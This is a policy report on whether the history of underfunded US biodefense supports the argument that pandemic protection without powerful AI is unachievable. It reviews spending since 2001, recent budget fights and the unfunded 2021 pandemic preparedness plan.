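# Does chronic underinvestment in biodefense show that pandemic protection without AI is unachievable?

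## The argument and what it would have to show

Biodefense is the work of protecting people against disease outbreaks, whether they start in nature, in a laboratory accident or in a deliberate attack. It covers prevention, early detection, protective equipment, medicines, vaccines and outbreak response. Much of it is well understood, and experts have recommended it to governments for decades, but governments have mostly funded only a small part of it. They increase funding during an outbreak and cut it afterward, a pattern known as the panic-and-neglect cycle.

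This record of underinvestment can also serve as evidence in a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI). Some AI developers and philosophers argue that powerful AI, though itself dangerous, could protect humanity from other dangers, including engineered pandemics, which are outbreaks of a germ that somebody has designed or altered. The necessity argument is that the risks of developing powerful AI are worth taking because no less risky route to pandemic protection is realistic. The less risky route is non-AI protection, meaning any pandemic protection that does not depend on building general AI more powerful than today's.

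Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Engineered pandemics are a grave danger.
2. Governments have known for decades how to provide non-AI protection and have underfunded it.
3. So the world will not achieve non-AI protection.
4. AI-based defense, meaning pandemic protection that relies on AI, would work.
5. So it is right to accept the risks of developing powerful AI.

### Who holds which step

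The argument as a whole is a reconstruction. Various people have defended individual steps in print, and some of them reject the adjacent steps.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that few people have both the skill and the desire to release a plague, and that an AI system able to guide an unskilled person through the work would remove that protection. He does not expect an attack as soon as one becomes feasible, but he sees a serious risk of a major one across millions of people over a few years, with deaths possibly in the millions. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that successful biological attacks are exceedingly rare, and David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term resilience, points out there that most people have no wish to commit terrorism. Amodei considers it the best objection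 to his view that people may not be inclined to do what AI makes possible, but he still thinks this is weak protection. Past attacks were rare when the skill was scarce, so their low number is less reassuring if AI makes that skill common. But if AI increases the danger, the danger is harder to use as an argument for more powerful AI, and some critics object that AI would worsen biological risk before reducing it.

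*Three lines of defence*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's written evidence to a British parliamentary inquiry, is a useful source on the underfunding. Ord ranks engineered pandemics among the largest threats to humanity's survival this century, second only to AI among the specific dangers he lists. An annex, taken from research by Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, describes how preparation increases after a disaster and can then fade. Its remedies are protected budgets, oversight bodies and long-term commitments. Ord himself proposed risk units in government departments, a senior adviser to oversee them and an independent institute to audit the work, at a cost of £8.26 million a year for all extreme risks together. He accepts that the danger is real and neglected, and concludes that the government should fix the neglect.

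Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an early investor in OpenAI, is the plainest advocate of the claim that ordinary protection will not arrive. In *“Superagency” explores how AI can enhance human potential to new heights* (Marketplace, 2025), he said of pandemics much worse than COVID-19 that AI was "the only way that I can think to solve them", by detecting and analysing them and creating vaccines and cures. He thought nothing else would work fast enough. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, reasoned similarly about climate change in an interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025). He doubted that collective action would come together quickly enough, and compared AI to the cavalry. Stephen McAleese, in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), suggested that humanity on its own might not be competent enough to develop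 technologies such as synthetic biology safely.

None of the three bases the claim on government spending on biodefense. Hoffman appeals to speed, Hassabis to a different problem, and McAleese to a general doubt about human competence. This report therefore reconstructs the inference from the funding record to the conclusion that pandemic protection without AI is unachievable. The inference is easy to make, though, and it would supply the evidence that Hoffman's remark lacks.

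In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) lists countering new bioweapons among the things that an aligned superintelligence (one that reliably pursues what people want from it) could do. Amodei is much less hopeful about AI-based defense. He notes that germs spread by themselves, while detection, vaccination and treatment have to be organised across large numbers of people very quickly. He wants AI to help shift this balance, but thinks expectations of defense should be limited for now. In a later post, quoted in *The pessimist* (2026), he called defense "a multi-year operational task in the best case" and pointed to Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for COVID-19 vaccines. The necessity argument matters in practice only if AI-based defense would work, and one of the people most worried about engineered pandemics doubts that it would.

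Bostrom also comes closest to the conclusion. He likens superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average, and a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching at once raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. However, almost all of that gain comes from ending ageing, and very little from preventing pandemics. Bostrom also counts only the interests of people already alive. He leaves to later work the perspective of all future generations, which gives extinction far more weight. His argument can't simply be applied to biodefense. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, and finds that position abhorrent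 in present circumstances.

McAleese calls the need to counter other dangerous technologies the strongest argument for hastening superintelligence, but he does not recommend hastening it, because that would also leave less time to make AI safe. He prefers to slow dangerous technologies, including advanced AI, and speed up protective ones.

Optimists about AI need not make the necessity argument. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and early 2026. Optimists' main answers to existential risk included that no credible path leads to superintelligence soon, which ten speakers argued, and that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to do such harm because it was designed rather than evolved. Both are reasons to think the danger from AI is small, whereas people who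 make the necessity argument grant the danger and claim that it is worth accepting.

### Narrow tools and general systems

"AI-based defense" covers two very different things. One is a narrow tool built for a particular job, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, or software that looks for signs of an outbreak in hospital data. The other is a future general system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. McAleese's paper uses Bostrom's definition of the most capable kind of general system, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

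The 2023 essay *Existential Threats and Artificial Intelligence Solutions* shows how easily the case for advanced AI can be confused with the case for tools that don't depend on it. It responds to an open letter asking for a six-month halt to systems more advanced than GPT-4, and argues that humanity faces greater existential risk by not pursuing advanced AI than by pursuing it. Its pandemic examples are AlphaFold, early detection and a study that linked Amazon reviews complaining of no smell to the spread of COVID-19. The essay concedes that the last is not AI. A halt to more powerful general models would have left all three in place.

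The necessity argument is meant to justify the risks of *powerful* AI, so it holds only if general systems can provide protection that narrow tools cannot. If a narrow tool can design the vaccine, it is a less risky alternative, like masks and air filters, and counts against the argument. The category of non-AI protection is therefore slightly misnamed, since it covers all protection that does not require a new and more powerful general system, including some that uses narrow AI.

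### From "has not been done" to "cannot be done"

Even if engineered pandemics are as dangerous as Amodei fears, governments have been as negligent as their critics believe, and a superintelligence could stop any outbreak, a government that could buy adequate protection by other means would still have an alternative to gambling on AI. The argument therefore has to show that adequate protection without AI is unachievable, which is a much stronger claim than that governments have failed to buy it.

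A small model shows exactly how the best time to launch advanced AI depends on the risk from everything else. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighed the danger of launching against the danger of waiting. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept an AI risk of a few percent, though he called any such figure very speculative. Let *h* be the background hazard, the yearly rate of catastrophe from all causes other than AI, and let *s*(*t*) be the chance that an AI launched at time *t* is safe. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is then *e*^(−*ht*) × *s*(*t*). It is highest when *s*′(*t*)/*s*(*t*) = *h*, which is when another year of safety work raises the odds of a safe launch by the same proportion as another year of exposure lowers the odds of surviving the wait.

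In this model, non-AI protection lowers *h*, which moves the best launch date later as long as safety work yields smaller proportional gains over time. Holding *h* fixed means assuming that nobody will do anything about pandemics in the meantime, which is the point in dispute.

### Three meanings of "unachievable"

Whether the route is closed depends on what "unachievable" means, and the word has at least three senses with different evidence behind them.

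Non-AI protection might be technically impossible, meaning that no measures, however well funded, would hold back a well-designed germ. Amodei's asymmetry between attack and defense supports this, but it applies mainly to measures that begin after an outbreak has started. Clean indoor air works before anyone has detected the germ. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, guessed that better air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate testing and quarantine by 3, and a modest boost to people's immune defenses in the airways by 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. An outbreak shrinks when each case infects fewer than one other person on average, so even a germ whose carriers would otherwise each infect ten people would die out. These are rough guesses, and they assume that nearly everyone adopts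 the measures. Still, anyone who claims technical impossibility has to say which of the factors is wrong, and by how much. The funding record can't settle this, because it doesn't show how well measures that nobody has bought would work.

Pandemic protection might also be technically possible but politically blocked. Legislatures would refuse the money and states would refuse the inspections, even when a capable coalition with a good plan asked repeatedly. The necessity argument depends most on this sense of "unachievable." One version of it, close to what Hoffman and Hassabis have in mind, is about time: protection would come in thirty years and the danger in five.

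The remaining possibility is that nobody has seriously tried to achieve pandemic protection without AI. In that case, its absence so far would not make it unachievable. People often expect extra effort to achieve a lot on neglected problems, those that receive little money and effort for their size, because the easy gains remain. On this reading, the low budgets that seemed to support the necessity argument are a reason to spend more on biodefense.

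### Why low spending is what one would expect

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude those who have not paid. Pandemic protection comes close. For example, clean-air equipment for an office building might cost $100,000, save the owner $40,000 in sick leave, and save $200,000 for people whom the occupants would otherwise have infected. The total savings exceed the price, but the owner's share does not, so the owner will not buy it. A firm that develops a vaccine against a germ that may never appear is in a worse position, because it has no customers in ordinary years and governments press for a low price when they finally need the vaccine. Taxes can solve this within one country, but the same problem arises between countries. Better biosecurity abroad lowers the risk to Britain, according to the annex to Ord's evidence,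 so each government has some reason to let the others pay. Politicians also have to spend money now to prevent an outbreak that would probably have happened under a different government.

Markets will therefore undersupply pandemic protection, and governments will be tempted to, whether or not a determined effort would succeed. A long history of low spending is about equally consistent with protection without AI being unachievable and with it never having been seriously tried, so it is not good evidence for either. Governments do fund other public goods, especially armies, which suggests the problem is not insoluble in principle.

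### What to ask of each case

Particular cases carry more information than the total, and three questions bring it out.

How much a plan's failure shows about what is possible depends on how hard people tried. A plan that its sponsors announced once and then dropped shows little, but failure despite money, a powerful sponsor and several attempts is real evidence that the approach is unworkable.

For each past attempt, the argument has to identify what stopped it or let it succeed. Some obstacles, such as a crowded budget year or a single government's objection, are local and may not affect a later attempt, but others would recur each time. Successes matter as much as failures, because a disease programme that governments funded shows which conditions were enough.

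The necessity argument is right that AI-based defense has one funding advantage. Companies can sell general AI, so private investors will pay to develop it without waiting for a legislature, which is not true of a stockpile of masks. But a vaccine that an AI system designs overnight still needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. If governments would not fund trials and factories before, a better design does not change their reasons. Safety within the AI industry is also a public-good problem. Amodei reports that the filters Anthropic uses to block help with bioweapons account for nearly 5% of the cost of running some of its models, and he worries that competitors can save money by dropping theirs. Hassabis told Axios (2025) that rules for AI work only when most nations accept them, which seems very difficult for the world to do. He gave climate as an example, the same problem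 for which he had hoped AI would make collective action less necessary.

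## American biodefense spending since the anthrax letters of 2001

In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news offices and two senators, infecting 22 people and killing five of them. The federal government was then spending about $0.7 billion a year on biodefense. Spending rose to about $4 billion in 2002 and peaked at nearly $8 billion in 2005. (Budget years here are fiscal years, which begin the previous October.) Further surges followed for pandemic flu, Ebola and COVID-19, so the United States has been through the panic-and-neglect cycle several times, and its budgets show how much of each increase lasted.

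### Checking the figures

Congress has required a yearly government-wide analysis of biodefense spending only since fiscal 2023, so the early figures need checking against other counts. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, mentions a $2.9 billion bioterrorism bill that President Bush signed in January 2002. Adding the $0.7 billion from the year before gives $3.6 billion. Ordinary preparedness budgets were already rising, so a total of about $4 billion seems right.

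For the years after that, the available checks are running totals. *Biosurveillance* cites a 2007 Department of Homeland Security report that counted almost $32 billion since 2001. *The Role of Genomics in the Identification, Prediction, and Prevention of Biological Threats* gives close to $50 billion for 2001 to 2009, and *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*, published in 2014, gives about $79 billion since 2001. The totals roughly fit the yearly series, though they differ somewhat in coverage, since the 2007 figure includes disease surveillance and the later ones are described as research spending. After the peak, between 2009 and about 2014, the running total grew by $29 billion, or $6 to 7 billion a year, which is less than in 2005 but many times the level before the letters.

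The peak also looks sharper than it was, because Congress counted toward 2005 a large part of the $5.6 billion it had set aside for ten years of purchases under Project BioShield. The programme buys medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and tests for use against a biological threat).

The official count is much wider, covering natural outbreaks as well as attacks, and including agriculture and foreign aid. The Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023) found $12.1 billion for biodefense in the 2022 budget, across 16 departments and agencies, and $11.3 billion in the president's ordinary request for 2023. Officials estimated the biodefense share of programmes that served it only in part. They left out classified spending and the emergency money that Congress approved for COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021.

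Inflation is enough to explain the whole rise from $8 billion to $12 billion, since prices rose by about half between 2005 and 2022. The definition of biodefense spending had also widened, so the rise doesn't show real growth. The comparison with 2001 is more reliable because the difference is so large. The health department's part of the 2023 request, $6.7 billion, was more than five times the entire 2001 figure, adjusted for inflation.

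### Emergency money and ordinary money

In a crisis, Congress mostly pays through supplemental appropriations, which add to the ordinary budget. It approved about $6 billion for pandemic flu in 2005 and 2006, when people feared that bird flu would start to spread between humans. It added $7.7 billion for the swine flu pandemic in 2009 and $5.4 billion for Ebola in late 2014. The first COVID-19 law, in March 2020, provided $8.3 billion, and later ones provided far more.

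Congress can label a supplement an emergency requirement, which exempts it from the usual spending limits. This makes the money quick to approve but temporary. The Office of Management and Budget excluded the COVID-19 supplements from its count because they were generally one-time sums, "not built into base annual funding". The base is the ordinary budget from which the next year's negotiations start, and a supplement does not raise it. An agency can buy equipment with such money, but hiring a laboratory scientist is risky because the salary has no source once the supplement runs out. After 2001, many of the roughly 2,000 American public health laboratories did hire staff, upgrade their equipment and arrange to be available around the clock. *Giants on Clay Feet* describes the surge in laboratory spending as brief.

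The ordinary budget has a different weakness because Congress usually sets it one year at a time. A new vaccine takes many years to develop, so a company that starts work on one for the government depends on many future votes for funding. The ten-year BioShield fund was meant to solve this by guaranteeing a market. When it ended, Congress went back to funding BioShield annually. Annual funding is a real obstacle, but Congress has removed it once and could do so again.

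Politicians also get little credit for prevention. If a health department stops an outbreak at 20 cases, the public sees a small outbreak, and nobody can identify the people who would otherwise have died. The preparations may even look excessive. Spending during an epidemic, by contrast, addresses a danger that voters can already see. Other countries behave similarly. *Follow the money*, a study of health security funding worldwide, found that almost all nations raised domestic spending during the COVID-19 pandemic, apparently in good part because the threat was new and immediately credible.

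Unspent emergency money becomes a target for cuts once the fear has passed. Axios (2024) reported that the budget law for 2024 took back $4.3 billion of COVID-19 funding that Republicans called unnecessary, which threatened work such as genomic sequencing and contact tracing. The same law raised the budget of the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the federal office that pays companies for late-stage development of medical countermeasures. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, welcomed that increase but warned about the cuts. The emergency cuts alone would suggest neglect, even though BARDA, a permanent programme, was growing.

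### Buying protection against the last attack

The Strategic National Stockpile is the federal store of medicines and supplies for emergencies. For about a decade, nearly half of its budget went to the anthrax vaccine BioThrax, according to a 2021 congressional investigation. Emergent BioSolutions, the only company with a licensed anthrax vaccine, had raised the price by 800% since 1998. Under one five-year contract, the government paid $1.25 billion for 44.75 million doses, or about $28 each. A later contract was worth $911 million for 29.4 million doses, or about $31 each.

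Officials had reason to buy the anthrax vaccine, since someone had just used anthrax in an attack and a release of spores over a city could kill a great many people. But anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, so it can't cause a pandemic, and the vaccine doesn't protect against the germs that can. Meanwhile, the government had given out respirators from the stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived.

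America spent tens of billions of dollars on biodefense and was still unprepared in 2020, but a good part of that money was never meant to stop a pandemic. Its failure to do so is therefore weak evidence of what pandemic spending would achieve. This matters for the necessity argument because people might otherwise conclude from that failure that money doesn't help.

Purchases of this kind also tie up later budgets, because vaccines and drugs expire. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) is the health department agency that runs BARDA, BioShield and the stockpile. The itemised list in ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) shows what the stockpile would need to spend to keep replacing products that BioShield bought earlier against anthrax, smallpox, botulism, Ebola and radiation. The cost rises from $126 million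 in 2025 to $947 million in 2029. The stockpile's whole budget for 2026 is $1 billion. If that budget stays flat, either the old products will lapse or almost nothing will be left for other needs.

Planners' priorities have changed since 2001. In ASPR's estimate of its needs for 2025 to 2029, emerging infectious diseases and measures that work against several threats make up about 65% of the total. Pandemic flu has the largest share of any single threat, and anthrax accounts for only $1.4 billion, about 2%. These figures are what the agencies want, and the budget does not yet match them.

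By March 2026, BARDA's investments in countermeasures had led to 110 approvals, licences and clearances from the American drug regulator, up from 86 in January 2024, according to ASPR.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration's budget proposal for 2026 would have cut BARDA's funding by about 36%, BioShield's by $100 million, and the stockpile's by $230 million. It would also have cut about $5.4 billion, roughly half, from the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency.

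Congress rejected nearly all of this. It did not cut the CDC's budget, and it gave the three countermeasure programmes slightly more than in 2025. It also raised the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main funder of American medical research, to $48.7 billion, though the administration had asked for $27.9 billion. BioCentury's *Spending law a rebuke to proposed White House biomedical cuts* (2026) called this a repudiation of the administration's approach.

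The administration then asked for most of the same cuts again. The official figures in ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request*, together with the earlier proposal, look like this:

| Millions of dollars | 2025 final | 2026 request | 2026 passed | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 1,015 | 654 | 1,050 | 654 |
| Project BioShield | 825 | 725 | 850 | 725 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 750 | 1,000 | 938 |

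About $105 million of BARDA's proposed cut for 2027 is only a transfer, because ASPR would pay BARDA's salaries from a different budget line. The other $290 million or so is a real reduction. The request would also end the $240 million programme that helps hospitals prepare for emergencies, and the Medical Reserve Corps, which has more than 260,000 volunteers. A budget line named "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" would grow from $10 million to $327 million, but that money is for making more medicines and their ingredients in the United States.

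Congress controls the budget, but the health secretary can cancel projects without its approval. In August 2025 the secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., cancelled 22 BARDA projects, worth about $500 million in total, that were developing mRNA vaccines against respiratory viruses. These vaccines give the body's cells genetic instructions for making a piece of the virus. Their makers can adapt them to a new germ quickly, which would be especially useful against an engineered one. A later secretary could restart the projects, but companies now know that a project can end for reasons unrelated to its funding.

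Funding for 2027 is still undecided. The House Appropriations Committee has proposed $105 million more for developing and buying medical countermeasures. R&D World reported that its bill would also cut the CDC's budget by $1 billion, to $8.1 billion, mostly from work such as chronic disease and HIV prevention, but would give programmes for readiness and emerging threats $184 million more. Hospital preparedness would lose $237 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own draft health bill on November 16.

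Neither bill has become law. The government is running at 2026 funding levels under a temporary measure that expires on December 11 (National Association of Counties, *Senate Appropriations Committee releases all twelve appropriations bills*, 2026). *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) describes another temporary extension as the most likely next step, and Senator Mike Rounds expected it to last until February or March. By December 3, Senate leaders were preparing to combine an extension with the yearly defense bill (Rosenberg and Rainey, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, 2026). An extension would spare BARDA the cut for a few more months, but it would also delay any increase.

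### The lapsed preparedness law

Besides funding, American preparedness depends on the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which sets out who does what. Congress passed it in 2006 and renewed it in 2013 and 2019. The law covers the development of medical countermeasures and requires a national health security strategy every four years. It also authorises two grant programmes that help state and local health departments and hospitals prepare for emergencies (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

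The core provisions of the federal pandemic preparedness law expired in 2023. At the start of that year, people in Washington considered renewal essential because the pandemic had exposed so many weaknesses. By November the effort had failed, and Axios' *Pandemic prep bill falls victim to COVID politics* (2023) attributed the failure to the wider dispute over COVID-19. In the panic-and-neglect cycle, interest fades as people forget. In this case, people remembered the pandemic very well, and their disputes about what had gone wrong made it harder to agree on renewal.

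Many of the law's powers have since depended on temporary extensions in spending bills (Reiling, 2026). On November 24, 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced a bill to renew the law. Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026) says that the lapse has created uncertainty for health agencies, companies and supply chains. The bill has very little time, because unfinished bills die when the new Congress meets in January. Still, it shows that members of both parties want the law back, and renewing it requires no new technology.

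### What the agencies say they need

In July 2026 ASPR published an estimate that developing, buying and storing the civilian medical countermeasures the country needs would cost $66.9 billion from 2025 to 2029. This includes the money that Congress already provides, and the shortfall would be $33.5 billion if funding stays flat. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reported that the whole shortfall falls in 2027 to 2029, when the agencies want $53.5 billion and flat budgets would give them $20 billion.

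BARDA accounts for more than four fifths of the shortfall. Under the estimate, its funding, including BioShield and pandemic flu, would rise from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027. No office is likely to make good use of nearly eight times as much money within a year. Prashant Yadav, an expert on the supply of medical countermeasures, told CIDRAP that the document lacks a cohesive plan and that scattered responsibility among agencies keeps the government from setting clear priorities. If he is right, part of the problem is organisation, which a larger budget would not fix.

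The shortfall is also slightly overstated because ASPR assumed flat funding at the level of the president's 2026 proposal, though Congress had already passed a larger budget. Using the actual figures for BARDA, BioShield, pandemic flu and the stockpile reduces the gap by about $2 billion, to $31.5 billion.

Other features lower the estimate. It leaves out the military's programmes and most of the work of getting medicines to patients. It also cuts earlier figures for anthrax, smallpox and Ebola products because they did not match what Congress had historically paid or what factories could make, so years of low funding have reduced the official measure of need. The estimate also comes out irregularly. The law requires an update every March, but the previous edition appeared in March 2024.

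The agencies that would receive the money wrote the estimate, and they did not have to weigh it against other spending. It also covers chemical, nuclear and radiation threats, so it is only a rough guide to the cost of adequate pandemic protection. A gap of $33.5 billion over three years is about $11 billion a year, or roughly 1% of US military spending. The United States can easily afford that, so refusing to spend it is a choice about priorities.

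### Whether spending falls back

After the anthrax letters of 2001, yearly American biodefense spending rose more than tenfold, then fell by perhaps a quarter and stayed at that level. These figures don't show "chronic underinvestment" in the sense of spending that returns to its old level after every crisis. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, found that presidents and congressional leaders of both parties had kept up these programmes for 16 years.

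COVID-19 also led to a lasting increase in biodefense spending, though a smaller one. The trillions of dollars that Congress approved for the emergency are gone, but the ordinary budgets for countermeasures are a little higher than before, even after inflation. BARDA, BioShield and the stockpile together received about $2 billion in the last budget that Congress passed before the pandemic, and they have $2.9 billion in 2026. That is an increase of about 45%, while prices rose by roughly 30%.

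"Chronic" is accurate in another sense, because funding has stayed below the stated need throughout. ASPR writes that appropriations for this work have "never been sufficient" to meet all its requirements. The panic-and-neglect cycle therefore describes emergency funding better than base funding, which rises in steps after disasters and then stays roughly level, too low for what the agencies want to do.

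Someone who believes the political route is closed can fairly reply that a step every ten or fifteen years is too slow if engineered pandemics may become feasible within a few years. This is the strongest support that this history gives the necessity argument. But the White House has not pressed steadily for larger steps. In 2022 it asked for $88.2 billion over five years on top of the ordinary budget, according to the Office of Management and Budget, but in 2025 and 2026 it asked for cuts. Congress refused most of the first round of cuts and has yet to decide on the second. A Congress that protects a budget against the president's wishes would not obviously reject a bigger one if a president fought for it. The 2021 pandemic plan and the 2022 request came closest to testing this.

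## The 65 billion dollar pandemic plan that Congress did not fund

In September 2021 the White House published a detailed $65.3 billion plan for protecting the United States against pandemics, with goals for each part. COVID-19 had by then killed more than 640,000 Americans. The president backed the plan and his party controlled both houses of Congress, but Congress never provided the money. This is the best single case for the argument that politics has made pandemic protection without AI unachievable, because voters had just seen the danger for themselves and the government had a specific list of what to buy.

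### Two plans for ending pandemics

Eight months earlier, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded panel led by former senator Joe Lieberman and former homeland security secretary Tom Ridge, had proposed a similar plan. *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2021) drew on more than 125 experts and listed 15 technologies to develop, at a cost of about $10 billion a year.

Vaccines against "prototype pathogens" were first on the list. Researchers keep finding new viruses that infect people, but the number of virus families they belong to has levelled off at about 25. Work on a vaccine against one virus often carries over to others in its family, so a tested vaccine for at least one virus in each family would give researchers a head start against most new viruses. Other items, such as genetic sequencing that can detect a germ nobody was looking for, already existed in some form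 and needed to become cheaper or more widely used.

The commission wrote that the programme would "effectively end the era of pandemic threats by 2030", and that this was more achievable than landing on the Moon had been in 1961. That is advocacy, and it suits natural outbreaks better than engineered ones. Unlike the Moon landing, defending against an engineered germ means facing someone who could study the list of vaccines and try to work around it.

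The White House's *American Pandemic Preparedness* (2021) made the same comparison with the Apollo missions, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense commended it on the day it appeared. The plan proposed $24.2 billion for vaccines, $11.8 billion for treatments, $5 billion for tests and $6.5 billion for the public health system. It also proposed $3.1 billion for early warning and another $3.1 billion for better protective equipment and buildings in which germs spread less easily. The remaining $11.6 billion would have covered smaller items such as stockpiles and laboratory safety.

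The main goal was to design, test and review a vaccine against any human virus within 100 days of recognising the threat. The COVID-19 vaccines had taken 314 days, which was a record. Factories would then have to make enough for the whole American population by day 130 and for the world by day 200. The White House calculated that Pfizer and BioNTech's five plants would take about three years to make 20 billion doses, but less than four months if the vaccine worked at a tenth of the dose. It also judged that nobody could keep factories idle until a pandemic, so the plants would have to make other products in ordinary years, perhaps cancer vaccines, and switch over when needed.

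None of this depended on general AI more powerful than today's, though much of it was unproven. Most of the 26 virus families the White House counted are less well understood than coronaviruses, or harder to control. If cases double every five days and nothing slows them, they grow about a millionfold in the 100 days before the vaccine is ready. Equipment and clean air would have to hold back the germ until then, and the plan gave them less than 5% of its budget.

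Beth Cameron, who ran biodefense at the National Security Council, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Call* (2021) that the plan did not cover everything, and listed bioterrorism, biological weapons and food security among the areas that needed further work. So even full funding would have left some protection against engineered pandemics to other programmes.

### The plan's own sum

The White House put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at roughly $16 trillion. If a pandemic like that comes every 20 years, the average loss is $800 billion a year. Spread over seven to ten years, the plan's $65.3 billion comes to between $6.5 billion and $9.3 billion a year, so it would pay for itself if it reduced the expected loss by about 1%. The White House also noted that the country was spending $20 billion a year on missile defense and $170 billion a year on preventing terrorism.

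The result depends a good deal on how often such pandemics happen. The White House listed 11 serious viral outbreaks since 1918, but only three of them killed more than 600,000 Americans: the 1918 flu, HIV and COVID-19. If a loss the size of COVID-19 comes only every 50 years, the average loss falls to $320 billion a year, and the plan has to cut that loss by 2 or 3% to cover its cost.

The $16 trillion also includes a money value for deaths and illness, as well as lost output and direct spending. Preventing a death avoids a real loss, but it does not give the government that money to spend on something else. The calculation also assumes that ordinary biodefense spending continues, since the $65.3 billion came on top of it, and that the new defenses work as soon as the spending starts, although the early years would pay for research that does not yet protect anyone. On the other hand, some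 of what the plan bought would last beyond ten years if later governments paid to maintain it.

The conclusion that the plan was worth buying holds up fairly well. Even if the expected loss is only a fifth of the White House's figure, the plan would cover its cost by reducing that loss by 4 to 6%. But the necessity argument raises a different question, which is whether the plan would have protected people adequately. A programme that prevented 5% of the damage from pandemics would be worth its cost but would leave people exposed to the other 95%. Adequate protection would have depended on whether the 100-day vaccine and the rest of the plan worked.

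### From $30 billion to nothing

President Biden first asked for preparedness money in March 2021, when he included $30 billion in a $2.3 trillion jobs and infrastructure proposal. By August, according to Common Dreams' *'Stunning': Democrats Considering Major Cuts to Future Pandemic Preparedness*, Democrats in Congress were considering cutting that to $5 billion. On September 3, the day the plan came out and before the House had introduced its bill, the White House halved its immediate request. The president's science adviser, Eric Lander, told reporters that the administration would seek at least $15 billion first and the rest of the $65.3 billion through later spending laws.

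That bill was the Build Back Better Act, a package of social and climate spending. Democrats planned to pass it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills with a simple majority. *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions*, an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, compares two versions of the bill.

| Date | Step | For pandemic preparedness |
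|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | President's proposal | $30 billion over four years |
| August 2021 | Reported plan of Democrats in Congress | $5 billion |
| September 3, 2021 | White House request for a first payment | at least $15 billion |
| September 27, 2021 | First House bill | $15.8 billion |
| Late 2021 | Revised House bill | $3 billion |
| August 2022 | Law as enacted | none |

Between the two House versions, the bill shrank by half, from $3.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, but the preparedness money shrank by 81%. Funding for public health infrastructure, which in this count includes training doctors and nurses, fell by 55%. Preparedness was therefore among the things Democrats were readiest to give up. Its original $15.8 billion was less than half of 1% of the first bill, so cutting it did very little to reduce the total.

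Of the remaining $3 billion, $1.4 billion would have gone to public health laboratories, $1.3 billion to developing medical countermeasures and $300 million to the drug regulator. The White House plan had proposed $41 billion for vaccines, treatments and tests. The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness* puts the total at $10 billion because it includes another $7 billion for state and local health departments and the CDC. Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security welcomed the $7 billion after decades of underfunding, but said the bill provided too little for developing vaccines against whole virus families. She worried that the plan would end up as "a smart unfunded mandate".

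The House passed the smaller bill in November 2021. Democrats held half the seats in the Senate and needed every one of their votes, but in December Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia announced he would vote no. The parts he later accepted became the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022, which deals mainly with clean energy, drug prices, health insurance subsidies and taxes, and contains no money for pandemic preparedness.

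Congress had provided some emergency money before the plan existed. The $1.9 trillion COVID-19 relief law of March 2021 included $10 billion to prepare for future pandemics, according to Common Dreams.

### A bigger request and a law without money

In March 2022 the White House asked for $88.2 billion over five years. The largest share, $40 billion, was for developing and manufacturing countermeasures. It also covered ventilation and tools for detecting a germ without knowing in advance which one to look for. The CDC would get $28 billion, the National Institutes of Health $12.1 billion and the Food and Drug Administration $1.6 billion. The other $6.5 billion was for work abroad.

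The request was for mandatory funding, which does not depend on a new vote each year. This would have dealt with the weakness of annual budgets, and it resembled the multiyear appropriations that the Bipartisan Commission had recommended. The new money, $17.6 billion a year, would have been about one and a half times the ordinary biodefense budget that the Office of Management and Budget counted in the same request.

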